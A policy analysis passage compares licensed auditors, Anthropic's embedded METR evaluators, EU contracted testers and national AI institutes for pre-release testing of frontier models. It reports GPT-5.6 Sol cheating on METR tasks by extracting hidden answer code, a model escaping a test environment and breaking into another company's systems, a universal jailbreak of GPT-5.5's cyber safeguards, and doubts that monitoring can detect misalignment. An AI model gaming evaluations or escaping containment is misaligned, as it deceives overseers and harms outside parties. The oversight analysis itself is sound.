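OpenAI published its plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on 2 June 2026, the day President Trump signed his order on frontier models. Anthropic has concentrated on placing outside evaluators inside developers' offices. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for every frontier company to do this, and Anthropic announced in October that it had started, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

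| | Draft Great American AI Act | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who does the checking** | A licensed auditor that the developer retains | A yearly auditor that the developer retains, assessors certified by CAISI, and CAISI itself | Organisations that Anthropic invites |
| **What they check** | The safety framework and compliance with it | Compliance, the most capable models before release, and progress towards AI that improves itself | Safety practices, incidents, models and how the company trains them |
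| **Who receives the findings** | CAISI, and states that ask | CAISI; the developer publishes CAISI's findings on each model and its own response | The public, after redactions |
| **If the developer disagrees** | Referral to an attorney general | It can still release the model | It can still release the model |

OpenAI's plan goes further than the draft Act in one respect, by requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to make them. A developer that rejected a recommendation would have to explain why publicly, and the embarrassment might change some decisions.

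The weak point is the deadline, because a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI lacked the staff or equipment to finish testing in the time set by law. Some limit is reasonable, since the government should not be able to delay a product indefinitely by underfunding its own tester. But under this rule companies would lose nothing if CAISI stayed small, and several developers submitting models in the same month could overwhelm it unintentionally. OpenAI asks Congress to build up CAISI's staff, funding and classified computing before making the tests compulsory. A safer rule would give CAISI one short extension and require the developer to tell customers that the government's evaluation was incomplete.

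OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws that cover the same risks. The draft Act would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models. A draft bill from Anthropic leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have replaced so much state law. Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the bill better but defended its overall record on safety. Outside testing would therefore come with a loss of state powers, and a legislature should weigh the two against each other.

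### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now work in Anthropic's offices, on its equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. However, the company can require them to redact some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

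The blogger SE Gyges rejected the comparison with banking a month before the evaluators arrived. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

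The point about authority is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors over findings it dislikes. The criticism of METR's social ties is fair but would apply to almost anyone qualified to do the work, including many of AISI's staff. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward choice by that standard, because in December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude, which gives it a business interest in the model's reputation.

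A deeper criticism applies to OpenAI's plan as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worried that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science could support it. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Good scores on existing tests may mean only that training taught the model to pass them. Until that changes, an audit of loss-of-control risk will depend heavily on the auditor's judgement, so the auditor's independence and willingness to publish its evidence matter more than in a financial audit.

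### What METR could establish

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a private evaluator can learn at different levels of access. In May 2026, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research and development was very low (METR, 2026). METR has no legal powers, but it got Anthropic to revise a safety document, and it later issued an updated review covering the planned changes.

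In its next report, which appeared in August, Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend, was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

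This reasoning matters more than the fact that METR agreed the risk was low. If the models were safe because they were weak, that conclusion will no longer hold as models improve, and a government that remembered only the conclusion would rely on it for too long.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They could test the report's arguments but had little means of discovering any incident that Anthropic had left out. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

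Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only small changes after hearing its comments, none of which altered their conclusions. That speaks well of the company, but a veto can influence what a reviewer writes even if it is never used. The six embedded evaluators started under the newer terms.

METR published its first results from that deeper access on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A government would want to know this promptly, because such a threshold is meant to give people time to prepare, but METR published the finding nearly four months after 15 July.

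Greater access also made the evidence harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

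Anthropic has a good reason for secrecy, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. A government could reduce the problem without employing the evaluators. It could require the developer to show officials the unredacted report, as the draft Act would do by having auditors report to CAISI. The officials would need a legal duty to protect the company's secrets.

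### Europe's contracted testers

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, hires testers directly. It offered €9.08 million in contracts, in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth is for software to run evaluations.

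*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, leads the group that won the first lot. The group includes SecureBio and SaferAI, with three other organisations as subcontractors. They will spend three years holding workshops on how an attacker might use AI, setting risk thresholds, building and running tests, and briefing the Commission on new developments. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) concerns the lot on social harms.

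The contracts are small. The CBRN lot is worth €1.8 million, or €600,000 a year shared among six organisations. That would pay for about two technical employees at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 each. Such a budget is enough to build good tests and advise the Commission but not to examine every new model in depth, so the AI Office will still need its own testers or much larger contracts.

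The Commission has a legal right to see the models, which AISI lacks. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small nonprofit contracted under these powers could in principle get access that a developer can refuse to AISI.

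The Commission will also own some of what its contractors produce. According to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the tender notice on a procurement site, the contractors must develop new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions and lets the Commission change contractors more easily, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests.

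Good specialists have several customers. SecureBio (2026) described the European contract as its second major government contract, after an award from CAISI. It also evaluates Anthropic's models for the company. Its experience with one customer probably improves its work for the others, but it could end up helping a regulator challenge a developer it also advises.

### A chemistry test from Scale AI

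In October 2026 the American company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it built with CAISI. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. They are realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, whereas earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose the questions and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them.

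Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the test. They were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models often disagreed with experts about how dangerous a question was, and they usually answered even when they recognised a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected refusals to increase as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find that pattern.

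These scores are only indirect evidence of how much a model helps a beginner, which is what a government most wants to know. Measuring that would require giving beginners a task with and without the model and comparing their results. A model that answers half the questions correctly might be very useful to someone who can check its answers, while someone who can't might mainly endanger themselves by using it.

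Scale did this work under a cooperative research agreement announced in February 2025, and CAISI chose chemistry as the subject. American law lets a federal laboratory contribute staff and equipment to such an agreement but not pay its partner, so this was a cheap way for a small institute to get a new test. It was also slow, as the benchmark came 20 months after the announcement. Scale could benefit later, and its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

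Scale also has strong ties to the companies whose models it tests. It built its business by selling them labelled training data and human feedback on their models' answers. In June 2025 Meta, which develops its own frontier models, agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. A company that sells training data should not also be the only holder of a secret test, because the questions could end up in a customer's training data, accidentally or deliberately. Scale has kept DualChem's questions private, and nothing suggests they have leaked. Still, CAISI could check for leaks by writing some questions that Scale never sees and comparing models' scores on the two sets.

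Under the draft Great American AI Act, a contractor, consultant or outside fellow could do AI work for a federal agency only after that person and the head of the agency had both certified that the work excluded functions that only government should perform. Scale's head of policy accepted this division of work, saying that the government had to analyse the results and make the decisions.

### Institutes in Singapore, France and Canada

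In 2024 Singapore named the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its national AI safety institute. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of public money, so the institute began with an existing team. The university employs the researchers, which puts them further from ministers than AISI's civil servants are, although the government still provides much of the money.

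The institute has done much of its public testing with other countries. In November 2024 it joined the British and American institutes in testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. It then led a larger exercise in which institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 it helped lead a third exercise, on agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyber attacks. The first two exercises used models with publicly available weights, so the testers didn't need access from a developer. Those exercises were useful for comparing methods, but they don't show that a university institute could get an unreleased model or handle its weights safely.

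In January 2025, France created INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI, without setting up a new legal body. It combines the national cyber security agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and a government unit that studies digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat steers it with the economy ministry. Each member employs its own staff, most of whom already work for public bodies, so INESIA is closer to AISI than its loose structure suggests. Its cyber specialists bring security clearances, and LNE brings long experience of testing. But LNE also sells tests and certificates to companies, and a director who depends on four employers may struggle to move staff quickly when a new model arrives. INESIA has taken part in the international exercises.

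Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A small office in the industry department coordinates the work. The National Research Council, whose staff are public employees, carries out projects for the government, and the research charity CIFAR funds academics, many of them connected to the country's three AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Canada has joined the international tests, but most of its money goes to safety research rather than to examining each new model. This may suit a country with strong universities and few frontier developers, provided its government does not treat the research programme as a testing service.

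Universities offer testers the freedom to publish, which CAISI's employees lost in June 2026. This openness is a problem when a test involves classified answers or a developer's secrets, because a university would have to exclude some of its own students and staff from the work. A hosted institute could publish its work on methods and released models while a cleared government team ran the secret tests, but the two would need to exchange staff regularly so that the better methods reached the cleared team.

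## One 30-day model test under four arrangements

Suppose a developer finishes a closed model that may be unusually good at hacking and offers it to the US government 30 days before release. Four kinds of body could test it: a civil-service institute such as CAISI, a contractor-run weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, an FFRDC that the Commerce Department has just created, or a private auditor that the government licenses and the developer hires. The draft Great American AI Act would have its auditors review safety frameworks twice a year, but this example assumes a law that also has them test models before release.

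Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days. Under the EU's code, 20 is appropriate for most evaluations, which would leave at most two for everything else. A more realistic plan might allow three working days for setup and five for interpreting the results, reporting them and deciding, with 12 to 14 left for testing. The setup and follow-up times are assumptions, but any delay shortens the testing because the developer has already chosen a release date.

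| Step | Civil-service institute | GOCO weapons laboratory | New FFRDC | Licensed private auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreeing access** | Institute and developer | NNSA, operator and developer | Commerce, operator and developer | Auditor and developer |
| **Secure computers** | Developer's servers, or a borrowed classified site | The laboratory's classified computers | The operator's site, once the government approves it | Usually the developer's servers |
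| **Cleared staff** | Some | Many, mostly weapons specialists | Few or none at first | Few |
| **Running tests** | Civil servants | Operator's scientists | Operator's researchers | Auditor's staff |
| **Interpreting results** | The same civil servants | Operator, then federal officials | Operator, then Commerce | Auditor, after hearing the developer |
| **Reporting** | To the government | To NNSA, mostly in secret | To Commerce | To the developer and the licensing agency |
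| **Deciding** | Government or developer | Government or developer | Government or developer | Government or developer |

### Before the first test

The private auditor would probably get access first because the developer is its client, but the developer also sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access depends on the developer's discretion and rarely begins more than a few weeks before launch. An institute can rely on a standing agreement, although the developer may still refuse, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. The weapons laboratory and the FFRDC each add a third party to the negotiation. The June 2026 executive order makes access subject to protections for confidentiality, cyber security, insider risk and intellectual property. Negotiating these could take up the first week unless the parties had already agreed on a template.

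In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that American developers also still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or which models counted as covered. The White House had shown companies the final framework at a meeting but had not let them copy it, so they were working from memory.

Next, somebody has to put the model on secure computers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework that calls for nearly finished models, high-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' use of the model during the review. Nolan takes these limits to cover the developer's own employees. If that is right, longer tests restrict the developer's use of its best model for longer, which gives it another reason to want a short test.

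The weapons laboratory has the most secure premises of the four, but its engineers would have to install an unfamiliar model on a classified network and repeat part of that work whenever the developer changed the model. If this took five working days longer than connecting to the developer's servers, the laboratory would have only seven to nine days for testing. A new FFRDC might have no approved site. The institute and the auditor could start sooner on the developer's servers, but they could not use classified questions there.

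One tester's setup mistake can also delay other testers. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a safety test because the security company Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. The model then broke into another company's systems. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after AISI's own incident in July, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. OpenAI has promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier evaluations. Agreeing on those controls before a model arrives would save time.

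A month is too short to get security clearances for new staff, so all four bodies would have to use people who already had them. The weapons laboratory is clearly the strongest on nuclear questions. Even its test could miss some of what the model can do if the weapons designers could see the secret questions but the people best at eliciting the model's capabilities could not.

### Running the tests and reading the results

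Thirty days is long by recent standards. The blogger miclchen used an AI model to compile published test periods for *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* and spot-checked the results. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and CAISI had a one-week window, while METR spent three weeks on GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

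Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that fail. Each of the four bodies would therefore mostly have to use tests it already had. That favours an established institute and is a serious problem for a new FFRDC, which would have none. But over a longer period, the developer may change the model so much before release that the results describe a different version.

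METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how hard test results can be to interpret. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

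In its system card for the model, OpenAI interpreted the cheating more favourably, suggesting that it might reflect better instruction following and training for persistence. At a civil-service institute, the people who ran the test could debate this interpretation and write the finding themselves. At a weapons laboratory or an FFRDC, the operator's scientists would write a report for federal officials. If the report gave only the 11-hour figure, the officials would not know that a different scoring rule raised the estimate more than twentyfold. A private auditor would see all the evidence but would be arguing with the developer, its client.

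Comparing a new model with older ones can be just as difficult. AISI could read GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning but lacked the same access to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, so OpenAI advises caution about some of the comparisons in its system card. To track a trend, a testing body needs the same access every time, whoever employs its staff.

### Reporting and deciding

A private auditor's contract can limit what the auditor reports. METR disclosed that OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A licensing law could take that right away from developers. A civil-service institute's reports can be stopped by its own government, as the administration did with CAISI's. At the weapons laboratory, secrecy might prevent scientists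 from telling the developer exactly which answers were dangerous, which would make the problem harder to fix.

Under all four arrangements, someone other than the tester would decide whether to release the model. In 2026 American officials sometimes made such decisions late. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and the government restricted it three days later, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. The government reportedly approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article from the Center for American Progress. Those 12 days are two-fifths of a 30-day window. The Center, a think tank critical of the administration, wants Congress to create a clear but temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure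 and court review.

### How many tests would be open at once

The average number of open tests is the number of developers, multiplied by the length of a test and divided by the time between one developer's releases. R&D World (2026) reported that one tracker put the median gap between a leading lab's releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. The base case assumes that five developers all keep to that pace, that every release gets a full 30-day test and that all 30 members of staff work only on testing:

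5 × 30 ÷ 49 = 3.1 tests open at once, with about ten testers on each.

A staff of ten would have only two people for each risk if a test covered five, such as cyber attacks, biology, nuclear weapons, loss of control and weak safeguards. If half the staff were managing the office or building new tests, each risk would get one person.

| Change to the base case | Tests open on average | Testers per test |
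|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 10 |
| 100 testers | 3.1 | 33 |
| Only half the staff available for testing | 3.1 | 5 |
| Ten developers | 6.1 | 5 |
| A release every 30 days | 5.0 | 6 |
| Two-week tests | 1.4 | 21 |
| Full tests for every second release | 1.5 | 20 |
| The 2023 pace of one release every 170 days | 0.9 | All 30 |

Doubling or halving any of these inputs changes the load per tester by the same factor, so the most important input is the one likely to change most. Between 2023 and 2026 that was the pace of releases, which increased about three and a half times. An institute would need 104 testers at the 2026 pace to have the same load per person as 30 testers at the 2023 pace. Growing from 30 staff to 100 would roughly offset the faster releases but leave little extra capacity for harder tests.

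Some periods would also be busier than the average. Each developer would have a test open for 30 days out of every 49, or 61% of the time. If their release dates were unrelated, four or five tests would be open 36% of the time, and all five would be open 9% of the time, or about a month each year. An institute of 30 people would then have six people for each test.

The base case comes to about 37 tests a year. By May 2026, CAISI had completed just over 40 assessments in total, according to its own count as relayed by the blogger stephenvantran (2026). Private evaluators would also have to grow. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists three model evaluations from 19 November 2025 to 22 September 2026. At the 49-day pace, five developers would release about 31 models in that period. METR takes no payment for this work, so auditors who charged fees might be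 able to do more of it.

Set-up time matters most for the new FFRDC. During its 18-month set-up, each developer would release about 11 models, or 56 across all five, before the centre tested any. Building a test as demanding as Zero Energy would take another five months, in which each developer would release about three more.

A government can control which releases get a full test more easily than it can control any other input. Charnock and colleagues suggest that limited access may be enough for a minor update to an existing model. The tester would still need to check quickly for itself that the update was minor, since the developer has an interest in calling it minor.

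### Dividing the work between the state and contractors

A contractor can build and run tests if the state can check the work. Irregular, for example, reports that it ran 226 challenges based on real systems, and that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Contractors can also maintain computers and check whether a company follows its own rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law.

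Setting a threshold is harder to delegate because it means deciding how much risk the public should accept. A contractor can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but the government should be accountable for deciding how much help is too much. It should also be accountable for resolving a disputed result that could delay a release. Officials can take outside advice on whether cheating counts as success, but if they let the contractor decide, the contractor may in effect determine whether the model crossed the threshold.

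The Federation of American Scientists' plan to use defence research centres as assessors follows this division, and the Federation compares it to FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. A broader mixed arrangement might look like this:

| Task | Who does it | What the state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Contractors, with weapons laboratories for nuclear questions | The list of risks to measure, and some questions that no contractor sees |
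| Running tests | Contractors | Reruns of a random sample |
| Maintaining computers | Contractors | The power to stop a test immediately |
| Setting thresholds | Government specialists and senior officials | The whole task |
| Judging disputed results | Government specialists, with outside advice | The final interpretation |
| Deciding about release | A senior official, if the law gives one that power | The whole task |

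With 30 government specialists and 70 contract staff, each open test in the base case would have about ten officials and 23 contractors. That is roughly two contractors per official, compared with about 33 per official at NNSA. If the government could recruit and keep these officials, they would have time to read transcripts as well as summaries.

This division creates handovers, and the most dangerous may come after a tester finds a flaw. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own external testing had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not verify the final configuration before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A mixed arrangement would need several days reserved for retesting and advance agreement on who does it. Otherwise the contractor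 might test only the old version while officials assumed it had checked the new one.

State officials can misread a contractor's scores if they don't know how it produced them. The contract should set the rule for scoring cheating before the model arrives and require the contractor to report results under the alternative rules too. Officials should also receive the transcripts, because they need to know what the model did the first time to rerun a sample sensibly.

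Secrecy may also keep testers from seeing each other's results. A weapons laboratory might find that a model gives dangerous nuclear help while a contractor finds that it can break into industrial systems, and each may not be allowed to read the other's report. Someone in government needs clearance to read both reports and responsibility for considering them together. The framework Nolan describes gives the review to various administration officials instead of a single agency, so a developer could receive several findings on the same model that no one has combined.
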